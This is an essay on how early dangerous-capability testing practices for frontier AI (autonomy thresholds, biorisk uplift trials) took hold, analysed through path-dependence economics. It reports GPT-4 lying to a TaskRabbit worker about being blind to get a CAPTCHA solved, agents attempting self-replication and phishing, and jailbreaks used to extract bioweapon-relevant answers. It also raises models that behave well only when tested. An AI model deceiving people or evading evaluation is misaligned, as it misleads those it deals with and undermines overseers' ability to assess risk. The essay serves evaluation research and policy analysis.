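# How Early Choices in Testing AI for Dangerous Capabilities Became Standard Practice

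## What dangerous-capability tests are and how a practice becomes locked in

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model has an ability that could enable or cause large-scale harm. Since 2023, AI companies and government institutes have run these tests on the most advanced models, usually before release. The main abilities they test for are helping people make biological and other weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks, and working for long stretches without human direction. Companies use the results to decide how closely to guard a model and whether to release it.

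A few organisations quickly settled many features of these tests, including what level of ability should cause alarm, what baseline to measure a model's help against, how hard to push a model to show what it can do, and what to publish. Other companies took up similar practices, and legislators have since written some of them into law. Economists have argued for forty years about how early choices like these persist and whether that does harm, and their arguments are useful for judging the tests.

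### One test from start to finish

In May 2025 Anthropic released its AI model Claude Opus 4 with a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. One of the tests addressed the fear that someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, could use the model to obtain and deploy a biological weapon.

Nobody can test that directly, so Anthropic used a stand-in task. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric of key steps. Uplift is how much better people do with the model than without it. Using the internet-only group as the baseline assumes that people without the model would have the internet. Anthropic chose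 this baseline because it considered the internet the "most easily accessible alternative" to an AI model.

The public version of Claude would have refused to help, so Anthropic gave participants a version without safeguards. Participants could also use a research tool and a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering. Testers call this kind of work elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, added software, repeated tries or further training. If testers do it badly, a low score is weak evidence of what a determined user could get the same model to do.

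The internet group scored 25% on average and the Opus 4 group 63%, each plus or minus 13 points, a ratio Anthropic reported as an uplift of 2.53. A third group, using the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, scored 42%, an uplift of 1.70. Anthropic had concluded from its threat analysis that an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk and that 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. Opus 4's uplift was below the lower threshold, and every participant's plan contained critical failures, but the company still judged the result too close to dismiss.

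That caution looks reasonable, because with a baseline of 25%, an uplift of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%, well inside the margin around 63%. The upper threshold is odder. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, pointed out that five times 25% is 125%, and that Anthropic had explained neither the scale nor where its thresholds came from. The ratio also depends heavily on the comparison group, so a different baseline can move the same model across both thresholds. If the internet group had scored 12%, the bottom of its range, the same 63% would have meant an uplift above 5; at 38%, the top of the range, it would have meant about 1.7.

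The score mattered because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company says it needs stronger safeguards. The policy groups those safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic had released every earlier Claude model under ASL-2 but moved to ASL-3 for Opus 4, as its *Activating ASL3 Protections* explained. The company added classifiers, programs that monitor conversations and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. It also added more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* described the launch as the policy's first real test.

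Anthropic took these steps without having established that Opus 4 needed them. It had lost rule-out evidence, meaning evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Rule-in evidence, which shows that a model has the ability, is harder to get and usually requires trials with people. In separate virology tasks that the model carried out by itself, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling the ability out, a score above 80% as ruling it in, and a score in between as calling for more testing. Given five tries, Opus 4 reached 83% on one task and 72% on the other.

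Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. A model that cannot answer questions about laboratory work probably adds little risk, but the user of a model that answers them well may still lack materials, equipment and manual skill. Later results support this. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet alone. A trial of mid-2025 models with 153 participants in a real laboratory found no significant effect on completing the multistage work. Testers may face a long period when they can no longer rule an ability out but cannot yet confirm it. Ho and Berg complained about missing detail but thought Anthropic was largely justified in acting during that period.

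Trials like this one are unusual. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a table covering seven companies, lists one only for Anthropic, though Ho and Berg also mention a trial for Meta's Llama 3. Automatically graded question sets are far more common. By Ho and Berg's count, these sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

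Those three companies appear throughout the history of the tests. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and links its tests to safeguards through its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic does the same through its Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory and the maker of Gemini, has a Frontier Safety Framework, and "frontier safety framework" has become the general name for such policies. METR, a nonprofit formerly called ARC Evals, designs tests of autonomous ability and reviews companies' risk assessments, including Anthropic's (2025) report on sabotage risk. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test companies' models. Both began as "AI Safety Institutes".

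### How early choices persist

A process is path-dependent when early events shape later outcomes because sticking with the first choice becomes easier or more rewarding. The standard example is the typewriter keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David introduced to economics in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985).

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, built a typewriter in the 1860s whose typebars hit the paper from below, where the typist couldn't see, and jammed when keys were struck in quick succession. He spent six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to reduce the jams, and in 1873 the arms maker Remington took on manufacturing the machine. The United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rivals had already found mechanisms that avoided the jamming. One competing layout, the "Ideal", had ten letters in its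 home row that could spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these jam-free machines began offering QWERTY too.

David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was designed from the start for Remington's QWERTY keyboard. A typewriter's value to an office then depended on finding typists who knew its layout, which David called technical interrelatedness. There were also economies of scale, since each additional QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines a better purchase, and each additional machine made the layout more worth learning. Training was also nearly irreversible. Manufacturers could rearrange keys more easily than typists could relearn, so the manufacturers switched to QWERTY.

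Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled the mechanism. The model's central assumption is increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable to the next adopter as more people adopt it. Adopters arrive in random order and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half initially prefer A and half prefer B. Puffert's *Path Dependence* adapts figures from Arthur in which an adopter's preferred technology starts with a payoff of 10 and the other with 8, and every previous adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff.

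| Adoptions so far | A-leaning adopter: payoff from A / B | B-leaning adopter: payoff from A / B | B-leaning adopter picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 / 8 | 8 / 10 | B |
| 20 of A, 10 of B | 12 / 9 | 10 / 11 | B |
| 40 of A, 10 of B | 14 / 9 | 12 / 11 | A |

Once A leads by more than 20, even people who prefer B do better by choosing A, so everyone after that picks A and its lead keeps growing. Arthur (1983) described the lead as a random walk between two absorbing barriers in an early version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. One technology will almost certainly take the whole market, but even someone who knows every preference and payoff cannot predict which.

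The tipping point of 20 comes from dividing the strength of preference, 2 points, by the gain from each adoption, 0.1. If each adoption added a full point, a lead of three would be enough. AI testing has only a handful of adopters, all companies and institutes, so early choices can tip the field only if each adoption counts for a lot. There is some reason to think it does. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a common method in which developers compare a new model's scores with those of an earlier model they judged safe. For that comparison, a mediocre test with years of past scores may be more useful than a better test with none.

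Arthur used a second set of payoffs, the same for all adopters, to show that the worse option can win. A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 0.1 with each adoption, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 0.3. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone after. Once 90 people have chosen A, the next person gets 19, but would have gotten 31 from B if those 90 people had chosen B instead.

### The objection

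The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed both the keyboard story and the inference people drew from it. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to its best-known challenger, the layout August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. David had cited wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis had great trouble finding the Navy study, as they recounted in the magazine article *Typing Errors* (1996), and eventually got a copy from a Dvorak association in Vermont. They suspected that many who cited the study had never read it.

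The Navy's study was poor. Its testers measured the Dvorak group's progress from its first test to its last, but for the QWERTY group they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests was alone enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. According to a later keyboard researcher, Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who owned the patent on the Dvorak keyboard, ran the experiment.

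Liebowitz and Margolis argued more broadly that persistence alone does not show that a worse standard won. Their *Path Dependence* (1998) separates three situations. An early choice may persist and do no harm. People may choose sensibly on what they know and regret it later, which Liebowitz and Margolis considered unfortunate but not inefficient. Or people may stay with a poor choice although they could recognise a better one and switching would be feasible and worthwhile. Liebowitz and Margolis counted only the last situation as a failure, and they doubted that markets produce it often. In Arthur's second example, for instance, the owner of B could sell it cheaply to the first adopters and recover the money later.

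Puffert replies that people rarely have the information in Arthur's table. They cannot foresee a new technology's later payoffs, so they may settle on A before anyone learns what B could do. He also notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed the mechanism David proposed, the early teaching of touch typing on one layout. Experimental evidence leans the other way. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes a 2009 paper by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who tried to produce lock-in to an inferior product in the laboratory and never succeeded.

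Liebowitz and Margolis made a concession about law that may be their most relevant point for AI testing. Their remedy for lock-in depends on someone who can profit by selling the better option, and they were less confident about it in law, where new rules grow out of old ones and nobody profits from improving them. A threshold in a safety policy is more like a legal rule than a product such as a video recorder. But even in law they had a counterexample, because when American states were writing statutes for limited liability companies, the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard one.

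Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) nevertheless warned in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that early design and governance choices can create "enduring path dependencies", citing the early internet as an example. Determining whether this has happened in capability testing requires evidence about each practice. Lock-in here means that a practice persists even though people know of a better one and could use it, because switching is too burdensome for any one party. Switching may still be worthwhile if companies do it together.

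### What to ask of each practice

A locked-in practice may have been justified when it was chosen. Arthur thought the most common real case was a technology that people adopt for sound reasons and keep after conditions change, and he gave the programming language FORTRAN and the US colour television system as examples. QWERTY may be another example. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) concludes that the layout was about as good an answer to the jamming problem as its designers could have found in 1873. Anthropic's practice of measuring success against the tools available in 2023 could become outdated in the same way.

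Arthur's mechanism works only if later adopters respond to earlier ones, so it matters whether they copied a practice or reached it independently. Five companies might all compare their models with internet search because it is the obvious thing to do. An identical number, a borrowed definition or an explicit citation is better evidence of copying. As the Navy study shows, a figure can spread widely among people who have not checked it.

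Judging whether a better option was known requires examining the alternative as closely as the practice it would replace. Ergonomic studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis found that the Dvorak keyboard's advantage was 2 to 6% at most, too little to cover the cost of retraining. Laboratory trials give stronger evidence about biological risk than written plans do, but they are slow and expensive, and Ho and Berg suggested running them perhaps every six months instead of for every model.

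*What kept the old practice in place?* David's conditions suggest three possible reasons: policies that depend on a particular test, past scores that lose their value if the test changes, and staff and contractors who know one method. The old practice may also have still been the best available. A quick switch once something better appeared would be one sign of this. For example, Sony's Betamax had a two-year head start in home video, but buyers left it for VHS, which could record a whole film.

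## The first autonomy tests and the numbers written into policy, 2023

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) took effect on 19 September 2023. It set out how often the company would test its models, how many tries each test would allow and what result would require it to stop training. The most exact rules concerned a model's ability to survive and spread without human help. They grew out of tests that a small team had run on GPT-4 and Claude earlier that year.

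### Could a model copy itself?

The team was ARC Evals, now METR, which was then part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Its leader, Beth Barnes, explained why it had started with autonomy in a June 2023 interview, *Crash Testing GPT-4*. She argued that most technologies are limited in the damage they do because someone has to decide to use them, and that this limit would not apply to an AI system that sought power and could act without human involvement.

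ARC Evals therefore set its threshold at autonomous replication, assuming that nobody tried to stop it. A model would reach the threshold if it could plausibly copy itself to another server and earn enough money to keep running there. Barnes and her team ignored when people would notice and whether the model could compete with other AIs for work. These assumptions made the threshold easier to reach than survival in the real world, and they meant the testers did not have to guess how the rest of the world would respond.

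For the GPT-4 test, ARC put the model inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then examined whether, with a cloud server, a little money and an account with a language-model provider, this program could make more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* lists some of the tasks, including a phishing attack (tricking someone into giving up login details), installing an open-source model on a new server and hiring people online for small jobs. In one test, GPT-4 asked a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated visitors. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment.

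People did part of the model's work in these tests. The team had no good way to connect the model to the web, so a person acted as its browser and followed its typed instructions. Testers sometimes had the model produce several options and picked the most promising, or corrected a fact it had invented to see whether it would succeed from there. Barnes described some of these steps as hacks to make up for the lack of fine-tuning, or further training on a particular kind of task. ARC couldn't fine-tune GPT-4, so it tried to identify the mistakes that fine-tuning would remove and fixed them by hand. This help makes a test more cautious when the aim is to rule out an ability, because a model that fails even with help is probably not close to having it. But the method relied on the testers' guesses about which mistakes fine-tuning would have fixed.

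When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that ARC had found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating. ARC's own account, METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), followed on 17 March and also covered Claude. OpenAI disclosed that ARC had not had access to the final version of GPT-4, which could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. Both improvements were relevant to what had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version, with its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge the risk, but it released the model without waiting for those experiments.

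### Four agents and twelve tasks

On 1 August 2023 ARC Evals published a longer study, which it called its first public report. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) gave the ability a fuller name, "autonomous replication and adaptation", and defined it more strictly. A system has this ability to the extent that it can do four things by itself: make money, spend money on computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and notice when a strategy is failing and try another.

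The list did not include escaping from the developer's computers, because the team wanted a threshold that would still be useful if someone had leaked or stolen the model. The team chose replication as the line partly because it thought testing would stop giving useful upper limits once a model could replicate. Testers can say something about what one copy of a model can do in an afternoon, but much less about what thousands or millions of copies could do over years while improving themselves and paying people for help.

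Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, each made up of a language model and "scaffolding", the software that lets the model act. The scaffolding sent the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model wrote down its reasoning and chose an action. The scaffolding then carried out the action, added the result to the text, and repeated the cycle. Three agents used GPT-4 and one used Claude. The simplest could only reason and run commands, while the others could also browse the web and delegate.

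The twelve tasks ranged from finding a password on a computer to carrying out a full phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part. People supervised every run, intercepted emails and played the student. They also overrode refusals, because the tests were meant to measure the agents' ability, not their willingness. In the phishing run by the GPT-4 agent with the fullest set of tools, they overrode refusals by changing ten of the model's replies, about 6% of its actions.

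Each agent tried each task once, for a total of 48 runs. Nine succeeded and three succeeded partly. All four agents found the password, two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up an election figure on Wikipedia and one listed the BBC's most-read articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks. In the phishing run, the agent made a sensible plan, then researched a different person with the same name, built an unconvincing copy of a login page and got stuck trying to find somewhere to host it. In other runs, agents got caught in loops, invented answers or, in a few cases, shut themselves down by mistake.

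The team had chosen tasks that it believed were easier than surviving in the wild. An agent that could replicate should be able to do most or all of them, so failing most of them was good evidence that these agents were far from the threshold. This design is well suited to ruling out a capability. The team had developed its browsing tool partly on tasks in the test, which may have raised the scores, but this did little to weaken the conclusion because the agents failed anyway.

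Kinniment and colleagues warned that the models behind those four agents might do substantially better with fine-tuning or better scaffolding. They also warned that their tests gave little assurance about a next generation trained with, for example, 100 times the effective compute, unless someone tested those models during training. They had a hint that fine-tuning mattered. An agent built on a pre-release GPT-4 completed one task, while a similar agent built on the released version, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, completed four. The comparison is weak because the pre-release model could also process far less text at once, about 6,000 words compared with roughly 24,000 (32,000 tokens), and the whole difference comes from three single runs.

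Readers at first had to take much of this on trust because the August version left out the transcripts and agent details. The team worried about helping people build dangerous systems, as *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* noted. A later version linked to full transcripts. The caution about future models was justified. *ANCHOR* (2026) cites later work by Pan and colleagues that found 11 of 32 systems able to replicate themselves, though copying is only one part of ARC Evals' definition.

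### The general method

Between ARC's first tests and its August report, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out what such tests were for. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC. The paper proposed that developers test models for dangerous capabilities and for "alignment", meaning whether a model tends to use its capabilities harmfully. Developers would then use the results in deciding whether to continue training, whether and how to release the model, how well to secure it and what to tell outsiders.

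The paper's rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it was misaligned. Under this rule, a risk assessment depends mainly on capability tests until a developer can show that the model will behave. Barnes argued similarly that capabilities should be tested first, because alignment was not yet good enough to rely on for safety and a model that refused a harmful request could often be persuaded to comply.

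Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities:

- cyberattack
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- acquiring weapons
- long-term planning
- building AI systems
- awareness of its own situation
- self-proliferation, which was close to what ARC Evals was testing

They suggested studying smaller models for early warnings and testing "at regular intervals" during training. They did not say how long the intervals should be, how many tries a model should get, or what score should stop a training run.

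"Model evaluation for extreme risks" described specific ways testing could go wrong. A model may have abilities nobody yet knows how to bring out. GPT-3 had been out for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance. A model that recognised a test might behave well only during the test. Developers might also train a model to pass, much as Volkswagen had rigged its cars for emissions tests, so the paper advised keeping some tests private. Four months later, Anthropic published its five autonomy tasks in full and promised to replace any that turned up in a model's training data.

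Very few people shaped this work. Paul Christiano of ARC co-wrote both papers, and Anthropic wrote that its policy followed the spirit of a framework he and ARC Evals were developing. Anthropic also thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice". Hardly anyone else had run such tests, so Anthropic had few other people to ask. ARC Evals was meanwhile testing models in partnership with Anthropic and OpenAI, and was considering whether to propose voluntary standards and certify companies against them. Anthropic also defined catastrophe much as Shevlane and colleagues had. They wrote of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Anthropic of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The similarities between ARC's tests and Anthropic's policy therefore came from direct influence rather than independent work.

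### The numbers in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic chose two dangers from the longer list, misuse and autonomy. It said it had focused on the catastrophes it thought likely to arise first and expected to be able to design reasonable tests for. It gave no score for misuse, only a plan to work out the threats, then the abilities that would make them worse, then the tests. It gave exact numbers for autonomy, where ARC Evals already had tests to build on.

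The autonomy rules set out what Anthropic called a warning-sign test, meant to trigger below the level of real concern so that there would be time to act. Three of its five tasks involved hacking: imitating an online service to collect users' access keys, spreading a program across barely protected machines on a test network, and exploiting a planted flaw in a server. Another was to retrain an open-source language model so that it misbehaved on cue, and the last was an ordinary programming job. If a model passed enough of the tasks and the next level of safeguards was not ready, Anthropic would pause training and study the risk.

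| Rule | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|
| Five tasks, each taking an expert 2–8 hours | Simpler steps towards full replication; no reason for the range or for having five |
| One success in ten tries passes a task | A model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved easily |
| Passing half the tasks triggers the rule | A "conservative" level that creates the safety buffer |
| About $1,000 of computing per attempt | Roughly the cost of an expert's time for eight hours |
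| Retest at every 4x of effective compute | Limits how far a model can overshoot between tests; no reason for 4x |
| Retest every three months | Catches gains from fine-tuning and tools; no reason for three months |
| Safety buffer of 6x | Larger than 4x, so training can continue during testing |
| Count what a model could do after extra work costing under 1% of its training | Someone could steal a model and fine-tune it; no reason for 1% |

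Most of the reasons explain why Anthropic wanted a rule of that kind, but not why it chose the number. The budget is an exception, because $1,000 for eight hours valued an expert's time at $125 an hour, a rate readers could check and dispute. A full round of ten tries at five tasks would cost at most $50,000 in computing. Anthropic also described a task's difficulty by the hours an expert would need, and METR later built its "time horizon" measure on the same idea.

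The 1% figure was part of the definition of a dangerous model. A model belonged at the next safety level if it already had the relevant abilities or could gain them through additional work costing less than 1% of what it cost to train. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that would allow just under $1 million for fine-tuning, scaffolding and tools. Anthropic noted that someone could almost certainly remove a model's trained-in refusals for less. Barnes had described a related idea in June, in which an auditor would receive the unmodified model and a fixed budget for improving it. For its own tests, Anthropic promised to use something close to its best methods, though it did not promise to spend 1% of the training cost. Those methods included training on similar tasks, which at least filled the largest gap in ARC's work on GPT-4.

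The 4x interval refers to effective compute, meaning training computation adjusted for better methods. If an improved method needs half the computation to reach the same result, a training run that uses it and is twice as large counts as a fourfold increase. Anthropic planned to track this through measures such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The interval addressed a worry that ARC Evals had raised. Barnes wanted developers to scale up in small steps with checks at each, rather than by 100 times at once. Under Anthropic's rule, a 100-fold increase would include tests at 4, 16 and 64 times the starting point.

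The 6x buffer was meant to cover the gap between one test and the next. A model that falls just short of the trigger may have four times the effective compute by the next test. If real danger begins at six times the trigger level, that leaves a 1.5x margin in effective compute while the testers do their work.

This arithmetic depends on the buffer being 6x, which Anthropic had no way of knowing. Its test counted tasks, and the policy did not show that passing half of them corresponded to having a sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous model. Seven weeks earlier, Kinniment and colleagues had written that they knew of no evidence that results on such tests improve continuously with scale. If ability improves in jumps, the true buffer could have been 2x or 20x. Anthropic accurately wrote that it had "aimed" for 6x. The buffer also had to cover any gains from better fine-tuning and tools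 that the three-monthly tests missed, and METR (2024) later suggested a separate safety margin for those gains.

### How cautious was the trigger?

Anthropic worded the central rule in two ways. In the main text, a model reached the threshold with a "50% aggregate success rate on the tasks". In the appendix, it had to pass at least half of the five tasks, which in practice meant three, and one success in ten tries was enough to pass a task.

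Someone who read only the main text could think the rule requires success in half of all tries, a much harder standard for a model to meet. Anthropic probably meant the appendix's version, since the main text refers readers there for the conditions of success. A model that succeeds in about 6.7% of its tries at each task has an even chance of triggering the appendix's rule, but it would need to succeed in about 50% to have the same chance under the other reading.

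The appendix's rule is simple enough to work through. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of tries at every task, and each try is independent. The chance that it fails all ten tries is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so it passes a given task with a probability of about 65%. The chance that it passes at least three of five is then

10 × 0.651³ × 0.349² + 5 × 0.651⁴ × 0.349 + 0.651⁵ ≈ 0.77.

The same calculation for other rates of success gives:

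| Success per try | Chance of passing a task | Chance of triggering the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 5% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

The rule was cautious in that a model that failed nine times out of ten, too often to be considered reliable, would usually trigger it. But Anthropic accepted one success in ten on the grounds that a model at 10% could probably be improved easily. If so, a model at 10% on every task is already close to having the ability, and the rule would miss it almost a quarter of the time. It would miss a model at 5% about two times in three. Anthropic offered no evidence on how easily a model at either level could be improved.

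Using only five tasks made the misses more likely. Under the same rule with twenty tasks, a model at 10% would trigger it about 95% of the time, and the computing would cost at most $200,000. Testing the model again three months later would also raise the chance of catching it to about 95%, but Anthropic might have released it by then.

Real tasks would vary in difficulty, which could make the rule give odd results. A model that always succeeded at two tasks and never at the other three would never trigger the rule, despite succeeding in 40% of its tries overall, while a model that succeeded in 10% of tries at each of the five usually would. This is partly reasonable, because replicating requires many different skills and lacking one can be enough to stop a model. But it makes the result depend heavily on which five tasks the testers chose.

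The tries also might not be independent. ARC Evals had run its agents at a setting that makes a model's output largely repeatable, so ten tries at that setting would show little more than one. Anthropic did not specify a setting, but it required a person to read the records of failed attempts and find out why the model had failed, so that testers could fix problems in the scaffolding instead of counting them as a lack of ability. Done well, this review might matter more than the exact number of tries.

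### Provisional numbers

Anthropic described the five tasks in its test as "placeholders" for the evaluation it would run if it had to run one that day, and said they would almost certainly change substantially. It still planned to test people on the tasks more carefully, so the range of 2–8 hours was partly an estimate. Anthropic called the design of such tests "a nascent area of research" and compared the whole scheme to building an airplane while flying it. METR, the specialist in the field, later labelled its own guide to testing autonomy version 0.1 and told readers to expect many mistakes.

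This is a good defence of publishing rough numbers. In June, Barnes said her team was still working out how a threshold would operate, and Shevlane and colleagues had offered no figures for Anthropic to adopt. Without a number, a company can decide after seeing the results whether they are worrying. A rough number at least lets outsiders work out how often a rule would fail, as in the table above. No better test was available in September 2023, and no model was close to the threshold. Anthropic reported that a model similar to Claude 2 had fallen strictly below it in earlier tests, including ARC's.

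The defence fits the tasks better than the other rules, because Anthropic called only the tasks "placeholders". It presented the 4x interval, the three-month limit and the 6x buffer as parts of its testing protocol, and warned generally that the protocol would probably change. These numbers were also harder to change separately. Anthropic had chosen a buffer larger than the interval, so a longer interval would need a larger buffer, which in turn would need an easier trigger. This is a small example of the interrelatedness David described in typewriters.

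Anthropic also wrote a procedure for replacing a test that turned out to be too strict. If a model triggered the rule and further study showed that it was not close to being dangerous, the company could write new tests and resume training. The board first had to approve the new tests, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. This let Anthropic correct a bad test, and it later revised several of these rules. But the procedure would apply when training had stopped and the company had the most to gain from concluding that the test was wrong.

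## The first biology studies and the comparison with internet search, 2023–2024

In September 2023, Anthropic set exact numbers for autonomy but gave no score for misuse. It had decided, though, to start with biological weapons and to measure a model's added risk against the risk that already came from sources such as "search engines and textbooks". By the end of January 2024, researchers at OpenAI and at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, had published controlled studies that made much the same comparison.

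### Why biology came first

Anthropic had already spent six months questioning its own model about biology. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes how biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours red teaming the model, which means attacking it on purpose to find its weaknesses. They tried to get harmful information out of it, using a private version without the public version's monitoring. They also learned to "jailbreak" it by wording prompts so that it answered questions it would otherwise refuse.

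They found that the model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers. This was rare in most areas but common in a few, and larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help someone misuse biology faster than they could with the internet alone. It thought the effect was probably small but could become a real danger within two or three years. It kept the details secret. No group in the exercise worked without the model, so the comparison with the internet rested on judgement. Anthropic acknowledged this and called for repeated experiments to measure the speed-up against, for example, a search engine.

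Biology was a "test project" for a method that Anthropic meant to use on many subjects. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) later gave two reasons for prioritizing it. A virus can spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have removed some of the material obstacles that once protected people. There were also political reasons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had raised the subject in the US Senate, and the commitments that AI companies made at the White House in July 2023 named biosecurity and cybersecurity as major risks. These are good reasons, and companies could easily have reached them separately, so biology's appearance in every frontier safety framework is weak evidence of copying.

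### Two controlled studies

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported RAND's study in January. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) followed on 31 January and cited RAND's study as the only earlier source of data comparing a language model with existing resources.

| | RAND | OpenAI |
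|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 teams of three in the main comparison | 50 biology experts and 50 students, working alone |
| Time | Up to 80 hours each over seven weeks | One session of up to five hours |
| Model | Two unnamed chatbots that refused some requests | GPT-4; experts had a version that did not refuse |
| Work graded | A full attack plan | Answers to five separate tasks |
| Scale | 1 to 9 | 1 to 10 |
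| Average change with a model | 0.22 lower | 0.88 higher for experts, 0.25 higher for students |

In four scenarios, RAND's teams played attackers such as a doomsday cult and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while two others also had one of the chatbots. Four biologists and four security specialists graded the written plans, discussed their disagreements and graded again. RAND then combined the biology and operations scores with a geometric mean, so a plan could not score well on one strength alone. One team earned 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, so its plan scored √(4.50 × 1.25), or about 2.37.

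Plans from teams with a chatbot scored 3.30 on average, and plans from teams without one scored 3.52. If chatbots made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 64% of the time. No plan reached the range that RAND labelled satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of summer 2023.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of how large an effect the study could have missed. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of a chatbot runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. Because the study compared four teams with eight, the true gain would have had to be about 1.7 points for RAND to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A gain of that size would have raised the average to 5.2, roughly the score of the best team in the exercise.

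RAND added that best team late, after noticing that the others were struggling to get useful answers. It recruited people skilled at jailbreaking, and they scored 5.24. Mouton and colleagues credited the team's careful reading of scientific papers more than its chatbot. Only four experts graded its plan, and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Two further teams, with a chatbot but little experience of biology or language models, scored 2.12 and 1.25. A team's members seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot, and with so few teams, differences between their members could easily hide a real effect of the chatbot.

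Refusals also weakened the comparison, because one of the chatbots turned down so many detailed questions that its users mostly went back to Google, leaving them in nearly the same position as the internet-only teams. The study is therefore better evidence about the chatbots the public could use in 2023 than about the information the underlying models could provide. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND had overstated its result by announcing that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, when it had tested only planning.

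OpenAI designed its study to bring out more of what the model could do. It trained participants in prompting and gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote one task for each of five stages, from having the idea to releasing the agent. Each task concerned a different agent, so that nobody would learn a complete process. Within each cohort, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to use only the internet and 25 to use both the internet and GPT-4.

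Besides accuracy, OpenAI measured completeness, innovation, time taken and how hard people found the tasks. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, and OpenAI found no clear change in the other three. It described the overall result as "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. The experts used an unrestricted version of GPT-4, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time working around its refusals. The study therefore cannot show how much of the experts' larger gain came from their knowledge of biology and how much from the unrestricted model.

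### What OpenAI chose to measure

OpenAI used the internet as its baseline because earlier red teaming had shown only that models could produce dangerous information, and much of that information was already online. The control group could use any website and anything they already knew. Participants in this group were disqualified for using generative AI of any kind, including the AI features in search engines, and a proctor watched the experts' screens. The baseline was therefore the internet without generative AI, and even in early 2024 OpenAI had to enforce that restriction. About half the students used language models every day outside the study.

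This was a sensible choice for finding out whether language models added anything. It also showed that step-by-step protocols and troubleshooting advice were easier for participants to find online than OpenAI had expected. Since bioterrorism is still rare, OpenAI suspected that a lack of laboratory access and practical skill holds people back more than a lack of information does.

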